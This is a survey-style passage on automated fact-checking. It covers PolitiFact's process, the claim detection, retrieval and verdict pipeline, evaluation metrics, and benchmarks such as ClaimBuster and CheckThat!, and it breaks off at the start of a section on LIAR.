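# Automated fact-checking: claim detection, evidence retrieval and veracity classification, from LIAR, FEVER and CheckThat! to large language models

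## What fact-checkers do and how the work was divided into steps

Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of a fact-checker's work, which is to pick out a claim worth checking, find evidence that bears on it and reach a verdict. A claim here is any statement that someone could check against evidence. Most of the research belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, but fact-checking itself comes from journalism. Publishers have long checked their own copy before printing it. In the past two decades, independent organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain have begun checking what politicians and other public figures say. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, say one check takes from under an hour to a few days, depending on the claim. False claims spread much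 faster than that, which is the main reason for trying to automate the work.

### One claim at PolitiFact

On 23 June 2026, Donald Trump said in a speech at a truck plant in Macungie, Pennsylvania, that "the typical 401(k)" was up almost $30,000 in 13 months. (A 401(k) is a retirement savings account that US employers offer.) Two days later, Jacobson (2026) rated the statement Mostly False for PolitiFact in *Donald Trump exaggerates 401(k) gains during his second term*.

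PolitiFact rates statements by elected officials and other participants in US politics (Adair, 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). Trump's sentence was an obvious candidate because it gave a dollar figure and a time period for something many of his listeners own, and he had been making similar points since his State of the Union address in February.

*PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) starts with asking the speaker for evidence. In one case, the White House offered none, and a spokesman replied that stock markets had hit several record highs. Fact-checkers then look for earlier fact-checks, of which PolitiFact alone had more than 18,000 by 2022. Next, they search the web using varied wording and consult specialised databases, experts with differing views, and books. Finally, they ask what else they might be missing.

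The deciding evidence came from Fidelity Investments, which examines the balances of roughly 25 million savers every quarter. Its quarters did not match Trump's 13 months, so Jacobson compared the end of December 2024 with the end of March 2026, a span of 15 months. Fidelity splits savers into eleven age groups. Their gains averaged $9,454, and people aged 55 to 59 gained the most, about $16,000. Four academics answered questions by email. One noted that large accounts pull an average up, so the median saver had probably gained less than $9,454. Another estimated that a $30,000 gain would have required a balance of at least $200,000, which 10% to 20% of US adults have.

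Much of this effort went into working out what the sentence meant. "Typical" can mean the average or the median, and a balance grows through new contributions as well as market gains. Jacobson had to choose an interpretation before he could judge whether any figure supported Trump's claim.

PolitiFact has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), the reporter suggests a rating and agrees on it with an editor, and then two more editors join them. The group discusses whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reasonable reading, whether the speaker proved it and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating. PolitiFact rates a statement Mostly False when it contains some truth but ignores critical facts.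 The truth in this case was that share prices had risen by about 24% between Trump's inauguration and the speech. The published article lists its sources, so readers can redo the comparison.

### From newsroom routine to computing task

*Fact Checking*, a short workshop paper by Vlachos and Riedel (2014), turned this routine into a task for a program. It defined fact-checking as deciding how true a claim is given its context, which includes the speaker and the date. Without that context, many claims have no definite answer. One example was a statement by George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, that real household disposable income was rising. Income had risen in the latest quarter on record and in the latest full calendar year. But it had fallen slightly over the latest two quarters, and it had also fallen over the latest four compared with the four before. The broadcaster Channel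 4's fact-checking blog reached a verdict between true and false, which Vlachos and Riedel recorded as half true.

Cases like this led them to treat the verdict as a label on an ordered scale, so that a system could be slightly or badly wrong. They accepted that a verdict needs a supporting analysis, but they saw no practical way to define the one correct analysis of a statement. They therefore restricted the task to predicting the label, which a computer can score.

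To build a dataset, they went through 221 recent fact-checks by PolitiFact and Channel 4 and kept 106. (Thorne and Vlachos later gave the size of the dataset as 221, the number examined.) They excluded statements about causes, the future and matters other than fact, along with any whose verdict depended on material not available online. For each remaining statement they recorded the speaker, the date, the verdict on a common five-point scale and the sources the journalists had used. They left out the journalists' written analyses because the wording of an analysis tends to reveal the verdict. Researchers now use the term leakage for giving a system information it would not have when checking a new claim. Even 221 statements would have been far too few to train a classifier, and the sources ranged from spreadsheets to PDF reports.

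Vlachos and Riedel explained where the simple approaches to automation would fail, though they did not declare full automation impossible. A classifier trained on labelled statements would lack the necessary knowledge of the world, which the statement itself does not contain. A program that looked for the most similar existing fact-check could handle only repeated or paraphrased claims. Matching claims against Wikipedia might confirm that Crimea belonged to Russia until 1954, but checking Osborne's claim required calculations on data. Users would also have little reason to trust a label alone. Vlachos and Riedel hoped that even a program that only returned relevant sources would help journalists.

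Four years later Thorne and Vlachos wrote more bluntly that the fact-checking journalists do was "for the moment beyond the abilities of the systems we can develop". Their example was the claim that leaving the EU would let Britain take back control of roughly £350 million a week, which a checker must first restate more accurately. The Reuters Institute's *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, based on interviews with fact-checkers and computer scientists, also described the necessary judgement and sensitivity to context as "far out of reach" of full automation, but reported rapid progress on simple factual claims. Both assessments predate today's large language models.

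The 2014 paper's lasting contribution was its plan for dividing fact-checking into steps. A system would extract the statements to check, construct suitable questions about them, obtain answers from relevant sources and use those answers to reach a verdict. Every step except constructing questions resembled something NLP researchers already worked on.

### The standard division

In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) divided fact-checking into the steps that most later work follows. They dropped question construction as a separate stage and added justification.

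Claim detection picks out the sentences in a text, such as the transcript of the Macungie speech, that someone could and should check. The output may be a yes or no for each sentence, or a list ranked by check-worthiness, meaning how much a claim deserves a fact-checker's time. Evidence retrieval takes one claim and searches a collection of documents for the few documents or sentences that bear on it, which for Trump's sentence would be the Fidelity figures. Veracity classification takes the claim and the evidence and returns a verdict. Justification production adds a text that explains the verdict. Veracity classification is also called verdict prediction, veracity prediction or claim verification, though Guo and colleagues use "claim verification" for the verdict and its justification together.

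Many systems label each claim as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems don't assess the evidence itself. These systems treat a source, often Wikipedia, as reliable and check whether the claim agrees with it. PolitiFact's reporters must also judge whether the source is reliable.

Before Thorne and Vlachos published their 2018 survey, research communities had been working on overlapping problems without reading one another's work. The task of deciding whether an article supports its headline, for example, had three different names. Thorne and Vlachos gave this work a common framework by comparing each system's input, evidence and output. Their framework left out the choice of claims to check and covered explanation only briefly, two gaps that Guo and colleagues set out to fill.

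Researchers divide the work in different ways. Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking*, split it into two components, detection and validation. They include claim matching, the search for an existing fact-check of the same claim, in detection. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the current plan of a yearly contest in fact-checking technology, lists five tasks, including claim matching as a separate task. The steps come in much the same order in all these schemes.

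Dividing the work this way was convenient for researchers because each step could draw on a field that already had methods and agreed ways of scoring them. Claim detection involves classifying or ranking sentences, evidence retrieval is what search engines do, veracity classification resembles an established test of whether one text follows from another, and justification can borrow from automatic summarisation. A research group could work on a single step, assume the others were taken care of, and publish a score that other groups could try to beat.

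This division was convenient, but errors accumulate across the steps. If three steps each succeed nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A good score on one step may therefore be a poor guide to how well the whole system works. Many papers also left out some of the steps. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, cite a content analysis in which only 31% of the papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

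*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) draws on ethnographies and interviews to list nine stages of professional fact-checking. Two of them, putting a claim into checkable form and correcting a published verdict when new evidence arrives, are largely absent from automated systems.

A great deal can depend on the form of a claim, as the opening example in Guo and colleagues' survey shows. In a 2020 debate, Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back "nothing". Jacobson (2020), in *During debate, Donald Trump overstates manufacturing job gains*, found a rise of about 450,000 under Trump if the count stops before the pandemic, but a fall of 237,000 if it continues to August 2020. Under Obama, manufacturing jobs fell by 192,000 over the whole presidency but rose by 916,000 from the low point of the recession. Trump's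 sentence contains two claims, and checking each requires a start date and an end date that he did not supply. Systems that receive a finished claim as input skip the step of choosing those dates.

### How researchers score a system

Suppose a speech has 100 sentences, of which 10 are worth checking. A program flags 8 sentences, and 6 of those are among the 10. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that deserved it, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of deserving sentences that it flagged, is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

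F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is about 0.67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a program cannot get a high score by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious claim. Plain accuracy is misleading here because a program that flagged nothing would classify 90 of the 100 sentences correctly. Which kind of error matters more depends on the user. Zeng and colleagues describe a claim detector whose designers aimed for recall, reasoning that fact-checkers can tolerate some false alarms but do not want to miss a claim.

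Verdicts come in several kinds, and some are rare. If 80 of 100 claims are refuted, 10 are supported and 10 lack enough evidence, a program that always answers "refuted" has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for the refuted claims and zero for each of the other two labels. Macro-F1, the plain average of the three scores, is only about 0.30. It reflects the program's failure on the two rare labels because it counts each label equally.

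Retrieval systems return ranked lists, so researchers usually score only the top of the list. Recall at 5, for example, is the share of relevant documents that appear among the first five results.

### The methods in brief

Keyword retrieval finds documents that share words with the claim. The classic weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's count in a document by its rarity, log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a word found on half of them has a rarity of 0.3 (using base-10 logarithms), while "401(k)", if it occurs on a thousand pages, has a rarity of 3, so one mention of it counts about as much as ten mentions of the common word.

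BM25 refines this by adjusting for document length and by making each further repetition of a word add less to the score. In a document of average length, a word that occurs f times contributes its rarity multiplied by f(k + 1)/(f + k), where k is a constant, often 1.2. With k = 1.2, ten mentions count just under twice as much as one.

Both methods fail when the evidence uses different words from the claim. A page reporting that "retirement savings climbed" shares no words with "401(k)s are up". Dense retrieval addresses this with a neural network that turns each text into a long list of numbers, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the claim's. According to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), claims that need scientific evidence require this kind of matching beyond shared words,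 and informal social media language widens the vocabulary gap further. Many systems fetch a large batch of documents with a fast method, then re-rank them with a slower, more accurate model.

For the verdict, researchers borrowed the task of natural language inference, also known as textual entailment, which is to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "the average balance rose by $9,454" entails "the average balance rose", contradicts "the average balance rose by $30,000", and neither entails nor contradicts "most savers own bonds". In fact-checking, the evidence is the first text and the claim is the second, and the three outcomes become supported, refuted and not enough information. The fit is imperfect because inference datasets supply both texts, whereas a fact-checking system has to find the evidence and often combine several pieces of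 it.

From about 2019, the usual tool for such decisions was a fine-tuned transformer, a neural network that interprets each word using the words around it. Google's BERT, the best-known early example, learned general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as pairs of claim and evidence with the right verdict, until the network can label new pairs.

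Large language models are much bigger transformers that learn by predicting the next piece of text and are then trained further to follow instructions. A user can ask one for a verdict without fine-tuning it for the task, but its answer may rest on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses this by first searching for relevant passages and giving them to the model with the question. A system checking the Macungie claim could fetch Fidelity's latest figures this way, even if Fidelity published them after the model's training ended.

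These newer systems still divide the work into the old steps. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a single language model extracts claims, retrieves evidence and writes a justification with its verdict. But "claim extraction" now means breaking a given complex claim into smaller ones, rather than choosing which claims deserve checking.

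### The main benchmarks

A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed way of scoring systems on it. Four come up often: LIAR, a collection of PolitiFact statements; FEVER, which pairs claims with Wikipedia; CheckThat!, a yearly contest; and AVeriTeC, which uses real claims and evidence from the web. The dataset sizes below come from the surveys by Guo and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, which give slightly different sizes for MultiFC.

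| Year | Benchmark | Material | Steps it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Vlachos and Riedel | 106 political statements | Veracity classification, with the journalists' sources listed |
| 2017 | LIAR | 12,836 PolitiFact statements with speaker details | Veracity classification without evidence |
| 2018 | FEVER | 185,445 claims written from Wikipedia | Evidence retrieval and veracity classification |
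| 2018, then yearly | CheckThat! | Debates, speeches and posts in several languages | Claim detection and veracity classification at first; claim matching from 2020; writing full articles in 2026 |
| 2019 | MultiFC | About 35,000 claims from fact-checking sites | Veracity classification with unvetted search results |
| 2020 | ClaimBuster dataset | 23,533 sentences from US presidential debates | Claim detection |
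| 2020 | SciFact | 1,409 scientific claims | Evidence retrieval and veracity classification |
| 2020 | PUBHEALTH | 11,832 public health claims | Veracity classification and justification |
| 2021 | VitaminC | 488,904 claim–evidence pairs, many from Wikipedia edits | Veracity classification with the evidence supplied |
| 2021 | FEVEROUS | 87,026 claims with Wikipedia text and tables | Evidence retrieval and veracity classification |
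| 2023 | AVeriTeC | Real claims with evidence from the open web | Evidence retrieval and veracity classification |
| 2025 | ClimateCheck | Climate claims from social media, with scientific papers | Evidence retrieval and veracity classification |

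## Finding claims worth checking and matching them to earlier fact-checks

The 21 primary debates before the 2016 US presidential election contained 30,737 sentences. CNN published verdicts on 224 claims from those debates, and PolitiFact on 118. Before looking for evidence, fact-checkers had to go through the debates and choose which claims to check. Software can shorten this work by ranking the sentences, so that a journalist reads the most promising ones first, and by recognising claims that someone has already checked.

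### Scoring the sentences of a debate

Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington began building ClaimBuster in December 2014. It was the first fact-checking system to give each sentence a check-worthiness score between 0 and 1. *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates* (Hassan, Li and Tremayne) introduced the debate data and the first classifiers. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) gave a full account.

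The system sorts sentences into three classes. Non-factual sentences make no factual claim ("But I think it's time to talk about the future"). Unimportant factual sentences make claims the public would not care about ("Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant"). Check-worthy factual sentences make claims the public would want checked ("He voted against the first Gulf War").

The researchers took their sentences from the 30 general-election debates held between 1960 and 2012, keeping the 20,788 that candidates spoke and that had at least five words. Over about 20 months, 374 paid participants, mostly students, professors and journalists, supplied 76,552 labels. Roughly one sentence in ten was a hidden test whose label three experts had already agreed on. On these tests, a correct answer scored −0.2, confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one scored 2.5, and any other mistake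 scored 0.7. The researchers trusted only participants whose average score was zero or below, so offsetting one serious mistake took more than twelve correct answers. The 86 people who passed had supplied 68% of the labels. A sentence was settled once a majority of the trusted participants who had labelled it, and at least two of them, chose the same class. Of the 20,617 settled sentences, 66% were non-factual, 10% unimportant and 24% check-worthy.

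To let a program classify the sentences, the researchers converted each one into about 6,600 numbers, including its length, a sentiment score, the TF-IDF weight of each word, and counts of parts of speech and of named things such as people and places. Past-tense verbs and numerals were the most useful for identifying check-worthy sentences. Numerals appeared in 45% of check-worthy sentences but only 6% of non-factual ones. The best classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples. A sentence's distance from that boundary, converted into a probability, was its ClaimBuster score.

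The classifier had a precision of 72% and a recall of 67% on check-worthy sentences. Nearly all of this performance came from the words themselves, since adding parts of speech and named entities raised F1 only from 0.694 to 0.695. It did much worse on unimportant factual sentences (F1 of 0.31). It looked better as a ranking tool, since all of the 25 highest-scoring sentences were check-worthy, as were about 95 of the top 100 and 68% of the top 500.

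The team built a pipeline around this scorer. A monitor collected text from closed captions of live broadcasts, 2,220 Twitter accounts and transcripts of the Australian parliament. The scorer passed promising sentences to a matcher, which searched a store of published fact-checks using two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and one on meaning. If the matcher found nothing, a checker turned the claim into queries for Google's answer boxes and for Wolfram Alpha, a service that computes answers from curated data. If the answer clearly conflicted with the claim, the system could produce a verdict. ClaimBuster covered every debate of the 2016 campaign live in this way, but Hassan and colleagues considered the full system unfinished and tested only the scorer at length.

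### What CheckThat! asked for

Most later work on these early steps has been part of CheckThat!, a yearly set of shared tasks, or public contests in which teams run their systems on the same hidden test data. It belongs to CLEF, a European conference on evaluating search and language technology. Alam, Struß and colleagues (2025) trace its history in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*. In 2018 and 2019, teams judged which claims in English and Arabic political debates and speeches were worth checking and whether claims were true. In 2019 they also ranked web pages as evidence. The 2020 edition added claim matching to cover the whole pipeline, and used social media posts for the first time. The 2021 edition had tasks in five languages and a task on fake news articles that continued in 2022.

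From 2023 the organisers put more weight on auxiliary tasks. Teams had to decide whether a sentence was subjective, whether a news source was politically biased, or which authority could settle a rumour. The 2024 edition added tasks on persuasion techniques and resistance to deliberately altered text. The 2025 edition had tasks on subjectivity, claim normalization, numerical claims and scientific posts, in 20 languages. Of its 177 registrations, 83 became active teams, and 54 teams described their systems in papers.

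In 2026 the organisers returned to the core steps of fact-checking. The three tasks described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* were finding the scientific paper behind a post, reaching verdicts on numerical claims and writing the fact-checking article. Check-worthiness and claim matching remain in the organisers' diagram of the pipeline, but neither had a task that year.

Subjectivity detection is the auxiliary task closest to claim detection. The organisers reason that a checker can assess an objective sentence directly, while a subjective one may contain a claim that somebody must first extract. This does not mean that a subjectivity classifier can find claims. Hassan and colleagues had already tested an existing one on their 1,032 expert-labelled sentences. It labelled 826 of them objective, and 194 of those (23.5%) were check-worthy, compared with 23.1% of the whole set, so discarding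 the "subjective" sentences would barely have helped. Non-factual sentences in a debate are often questions, promises or remarks about the debate itself, which need not express an opinion.

### Scoring a ranking, and two sets of results

Check-worthiness began at CheckThat! as a ranking task, which requires a measure that rewards placing check-worthy sentences near the top. If a system ranks the ten sentences of a short speech and puts the three check-worthy ones in places 1, 4 and 5, precision at 5 is 3/5, or 0.60. Average precision averages the precision at each place that holds a check-worthy sentence, here 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, which gives 0.70. With the same three sentences in places 8, 9 and 10, it would be 0.22. Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of these scores over several speeches or debates.

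In the 2019 edition of CheckThat!, the best system had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.166 on English debates and speeches. In 2024, when the lab asked for a yes or no on each sentence, the best English F1 was about 0.80. Models had improved a great deal in between, but the metrics and labels were also different. In 2019 a sentence counted as check-worthy only if FactCheck.org, a US fact-checking site, had checked it, so the labels depended on one newsroom's choices and only a few sentences in a hundred qualified. The later English training data came from the ClaimBuster project, whose participants had marked about a quarter of the sentences as check-worthy.

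The 2025 task closest to check-worthiness asked systems to detect whether a tweet contained a scientific claim, a reference to a study or a mention of a scientific body or person. The best macro-F1 was 0.80. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned transformer of modest size, scored 0.77 and came seventh. One team had five large language models discuss each post until they agreed, with a sixth moderating, and scored 0.76. With only 240 test posts, gaps this small may be due to chance, but newer and larger models had no obvious advantage.

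### Is check-worthiness a stable label?

High scores on this task mean little if people do not agree on what deserves checking. In the ClaimBuster data, 99% of sentences reached a settled label, but only after the researchers set aside the labels of more than three-quarters of participants, whose answers differed too much from those of three experts. The labels record what this screened group thought the public would care about. Participants opened the four preceding sentences about 14% of the time before deciding, while the classifier saw only the sentence itself.

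Professional fact-checkers don't choose alike either. CNN checked nearly twice as many claims as PolitiFact from the same debates. Hassan and colleagues compared the scores of sentences that each organisation had checked with those of the rest:

| Organisation | Mean score, checked sentences | Mean score, other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.433 | 0.258 |
| PolitiFact | 0.438 | 0.258 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, and Hassan and colleagues took it as evidence that the scorer is useful to journalists. It is useful up to a point, but the sentences that professionals picked scored below 0.5 on average, and the researchers counted a sentence as check-worthy only above 0.5. Across the 21 debates, 1,260 sentences passed that threshold, or 60 per debate, while CNN checked about 11 per debate and PolitiFact about 6. About half of each of the three selections concerned the economy,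 but the scorer underrepresented social issues, which made up about 9% of the professional fact-checks and only 2% of the high-scoring sentences.

Editors can use information outside a sentence to decide whether it is worth checking. Trump's 401(k) claim at Macungie was more worth checking because it repeated points he had been making for months, but a classifier that reads one sentence at a time could not have detected that repetition. Some researchers have trained classifiers on fact-checkers' actual choices instead of labels from paid participants. These choices reflect real editorial judgement, but the classifier also learns to treat unchecked sentences as not worth checking, when the newsroom may only have run out of time.

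Hassan and colleagues also tested their debate-trained scorer on 1,000 political tweets. Only 19 of the 100 highest-scoring tweets were check-worthy, compared with about 95 of the top 100 in the debates. The drop is partly because check-worthy tweets were rarer. The whole set contained only 39, so a random ranking would have put about 4 in the top 100, compared with about 24 in the debates. Relative to chance, the scorer did about as well on tweets as on debates in the top 100. Still, a journalist who read those 100 tweets would have found only 19 of the 39 check-worthy ones.

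The best recent evidence on transfer across languages comes from the 2025 subjectivity task. Teams trained their systems on Arabic, Bulgarian, English, German and Italian, then tested them on four languages with no training data. The best macro-F1 was 0.81 in Romanian, 0.69 in Polish, 0.64 in Ukrainian and 0.51 in Greek. Romanian matched English (also 0.81), while Arabic reached only 0.69 despite having the most training sentences, so the amount of training data clearly doesn't fully explain the scores. Differences in how annotators separated subjective from objective sentences in each language could contribute, as could the balance of the test sets (five-sixths of the Greek sentences were objective).

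Despite these doubts, a ranking tool can be useful without reproducing an editor's choice, as long as it makes most of what the editor might want easy to find. ClaimBuster let users sort sentences by score and set their own threshold with a slider. The CheckThat! organisers also say that experts have repeatedly called this step especially important to them.

Another reply is to give the software the easier task of finding claims that can be checked, and leave an editor to decide which ones should be. ClaimBuster's F1 was 0.90 on non-factual sentences and 0.31 on unimportant factual ones, which suggests that detecting a factual claim is much easier than judging whether it matters. Almada, Mariano and colleagues (2025), in *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025*, cite earlier work by Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, who drew up rules for labelling claims with the help of experts and found them more consistent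 across time, topics and annotators than previous approaches.

### Turning a post into a claim

Unlike a debate transcript, a social media post may not state its claim in a sentence, and may mix it with jokes, hashtags and the text of a screenshot. Claim normalization rewrites such a post as one clear, checkable statement.

Almada and colleagues give an example from the English data of the 2025 contest. The post opens with "I guess the left is okay with this", repeated three times. It then reproduces what looks like a tweet by Dr Rachel Levine, dated 1 February 2021. In it, Levine thanks Vanity Fair for a place on its cover "this March" and looks forward to becoming president one day. The reference claim, taken from a fact-check, begins "US assistant health secretary Rachel Levine" and continues "appears on the cover of Vanity Fair's March 2021 issue".

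Turning the post into a claim takes several steps. The writer drops the sarcastic comment and the repetition, which is probably an accident of data collection. The writer also has to choose among at least three implied claims: that Levine is on the cover, that Levine wants to be president and that Levine wrote the tweet. The writer then replaces "me" with a name and uses the date stamp to change "this March" to March 2021. The post doesn't mention Levine's job, so a system can supply it only from outside knowledge.

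The contest scored systems with METEOR, a measure borrowed from machine translation. It pairs up words in the output and the reference that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. If P is the share of the output's words that found a partner and R is the share of the reference's words that did, the usual formula is

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 (c/m)³)

where m is the number of matched words and c is the number of unbroken runs they form. Recall counts for much more than precision, and scattered matches lose a little.

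Suppose a system's output for the Levine post is "Rachel Levine is on the cover of Vanity Fair", which a fact-checker could check. Eight of its nine words match the reference, but these cover only half of the reference's sixteen words, and the score is 0.52. If another system copies the reference exactly but inserts "never" before "appears", all sixteen reference words match and the score is 0.99, even though the claim now means the opposite.

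Eighteen teams entered in 2025. The best English score was 0.457, from a team that ran several language models and kept the output closest in meaning to the average of all the outputs. In the other languages with training data, the best scores ranged from 0.33 in Hindi and Punjabi to 0.63 in Tamil. In the seven languages without training data, they ranged from 0.13 in Korean to 0.53 in Telugu. The amount of data alone can hardly explain these differences, since Tamil had 102 training examples and English had 11,374.

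The second-placed English system came within half a point of the winner (0.452) with a simple method. Pramov, Ma and Patel (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, noticed that many test posts were copies or near-copies of posts in the training and development data. For each test post, their program looked up the most similar earlier post. If the two were close enough, it reused the existing reference claim. Otherwise it gave a language model the three most similar examples and asked for a new claim. The method won in seven of the thirteen languages with training data and did worse in those without, where it had nothing to look up. Some of its score therefore comes from recognising repeated posts rather than rewriting posts as claims. Pramov and colleagues left open whether the overlap is leakage or a fair picture of social media, where people post the same thing again and again.

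One of those duplicates also suggests that the highest achievable score may be low. An identical post about Mike Pence appears in both the earlier data and the test data, with different reference claims. The earlier claim is that Pence changed "his Twitter banner photo to Biden and Harris". The test version adds that Pence unfollowed the president, and it gives fuller names and titles. By the formula above, the first claim scores about 0.47 against the second, so a claim that fact-checkers wrote for the same post would have scored little more than the winning system's average.

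In other cases no system could have succeeded. One English training example is a post, mostly in Hindi, that asks people to share a video and praises those who share their food. The reference claim is about a Spanish radio station broadcasting Sanskrit verses during the pandemic. Presumably the claim was in the video. To see how common this is, Pramov and colleagues measured how much of each reference claim could be traced to its post, using BERTScore, which compares words by meaning in context. The average over the English training set was only 0.15. A METEOR score of 0.457 therefore depends on at least three things: how well a system rewrites, how closely its phrasing happens to match a particular fact-checker's, and how often the post contained the claim.

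### Finding an earlier fact-check

False claims come back, often reworded, so it helps to search for an earlier fact-check, a task called claim matching. In *That is a Known Lie*, Shaar and colleagues (2020) defined it as a ranking task. A system receives a new claim and a collection of claims that fact-checkers have already verified, and must rank the verified claims that help to check the new one above the rest. They built one test collection from political debates and speeches matched with PolitiFact's fact-checks, and another from tweets matched with fact-checks by Snopes, a site that investigates rumours.

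Shaar and colleagues' system, like most since, worked in two stages, fetching candidates with BM25 and then re-ranking them. They trained the re-ranker on the BM25 scores and a neural network's estimates of how close in meaning the new claim was to each fact-check's headline, claim and text. This combination clearly outperformed both keyword search and neural similarity alone. Many current systems re-rank with a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads the claim and one candidate together and scores the pair. Running it on all of PolitiFact's 18,000 or more fact-checks for every new post would be wasteful, but running it on 50 or 100 candidates is practical. However, re-ranking cannot recover a fact-check that the first stage missed.

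SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing, extended the problem to many languages in 2025. In one track of its Task 7, the post and the fact-check were in the same language. In the other, which proved harder, they could be in different languages, as when a rumour already checked in Spanish resurfaces in Polish. The organisers counted a search as successful if a correct fact-check was among the first ten results. Teams generally retrieved fact-checks with multilingual neural networks, sometimes after translating everything into English, and the better teams often re-ranked the results with large language models. Ten results are few enough for a fact-checker to read through, but a platform that attached fact-checks to posts automatically would need the correct one ranked first.

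Even a good match may not settle whether the new claim is true. Trump's figures for 401(k) gains covered a growing number of months, so a check of his February claim would not show whether the June version was true. A matcher that relies on similarity will rate the two claims as nearly identical. The earlier claim still "helps", in Shaar and colleagues' wording, because its fact-check lists the sources to consult again.

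### Finding the paper behind a post

Posts about science often mention a study without linking to it. One example on the CheckThat! Lab's *Task 1* page describes a Monash University study in Antiviral Research, in which a single dose of ivermectin stopped the coronavirus from growing in cell culture. The task is to find that paper in a collection. The organisers argue that finding the source matters most when a claim is false, because there may be no published evidence against it. A fact-checker can still assess the study's quality and whether the post describes it correctly.

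Each post has exactly one right paper, so the contest uses mean reciprocal rank at 5, or MRR@5. A post scores 1 if the right paper is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and 0 if lower. The result is the average over all posts. If the right papers for three posts are ranked 1, 3 and 7, it is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.44.

In 2025 the posts were in English and the collection held 7,718 papers about COVID-19. The BM25 baseline scored 0.43, and the best of 30 teams reached 0.68. In 2026 the organisers added German and French posts and enlarged the collection to 10,000 papers, all described in English. The best of 37 teams averaged 0.763 across the three languages.

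*SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (Rashid, Baniya and colleagues, 2026) shows what each stage contributes. The team entered for English only and came 11th. They ran BM25 and a dense retriever side by side and merged the two lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each paper by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A paper ranked third on both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317, while a paper ranked first on one and tenth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, so the method favours papers that both retrievers rank highly. A language model with 14 billion parameters then rated each of the top 50 papers from 0 to 10.

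The winning system, described in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), used larger models and an extra stage. It translated German and French posts into English but kept the original wording alongside. A dense retriever picked 100 candidates, and a second model re-ranked them. Kimi-K2.6, a very large language model, then processed the top ten together and selected the paper that best supported the post.

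| MRR@5 after each stage | Rashid and colleagues (English, test data) | Schreieder and colleagues (average of three languages, development data) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| Chosen first stage | 0.558 | 0.639 |
| Re-ranking | 0.644 | 0.742 |
| Choice among the top ten | not used | 0.765 |

In both systems, re-ranking by a language model added about ten points, but the benefit depended on the model. A smaller re-ranker slightly improved Rashid and colleagues' results on the development data but worsened them on the test data, and the same model lowered Schreieder and colleagues' score by eleven points. Good re-ranking is also slow. Rashid and colleagues' system needed about 11 hours on two graphics processors for 6,076 posts, or about six and a half seconds per post.

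Scores still varied by language, even among the top systems. The winning system scored 0.791 on French posts, 0.782 on English and 0.715 on German, where another team did slightly better (0.723). The problem was worst for keyword search, where BM25 scored only 0.07 on the original German posts and 0.28 on translated ones. Schreieder and colleagues also fine-tuned their retriever on all three languages, which improved results on German and French but lowered the English score by twelve points, so they used the fine-tuned version only for German.

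The best English score rose from 0.68 in 2025 to 0.78 in 2026. Some of that rise surely reflects progress, but the posts and the collection also changed. Even the baseline score varied between teams that prepared the text differently. On the same 3,905 English development posts, BM25 scored 0.43 for Schreieder and colleagues, who added authors and journals to each paper's entry, and 0.51 for Rashid and colleagues, who used only titles and abstracts and stripped links, user names and common words from the posts.

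The task is also easier than real fact-checking because the right paper is always in the collection, whereas a real post may refer to a study that does not exist. The winning system's last stage favours papers whose abstracts support the post. This is sensible when posts report research faithfully, but when a post reverses a finding, it counts against the misrepresented paper, which is the one a fact-checker most needs.

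## Judging a statement from its wording and speaker alone: LIAR

If nobody has checked a claim before, a system has to reach its own verdict. The quickest way is to classify the statement by its wording, perhaps with a few facts about the speaker, without looking for evidence. Vlachos and Riedel had doubted that this could work. Their dataset was far too small to test the approach, but LIAR, published three years later, was large enough.

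### What the dataset contains

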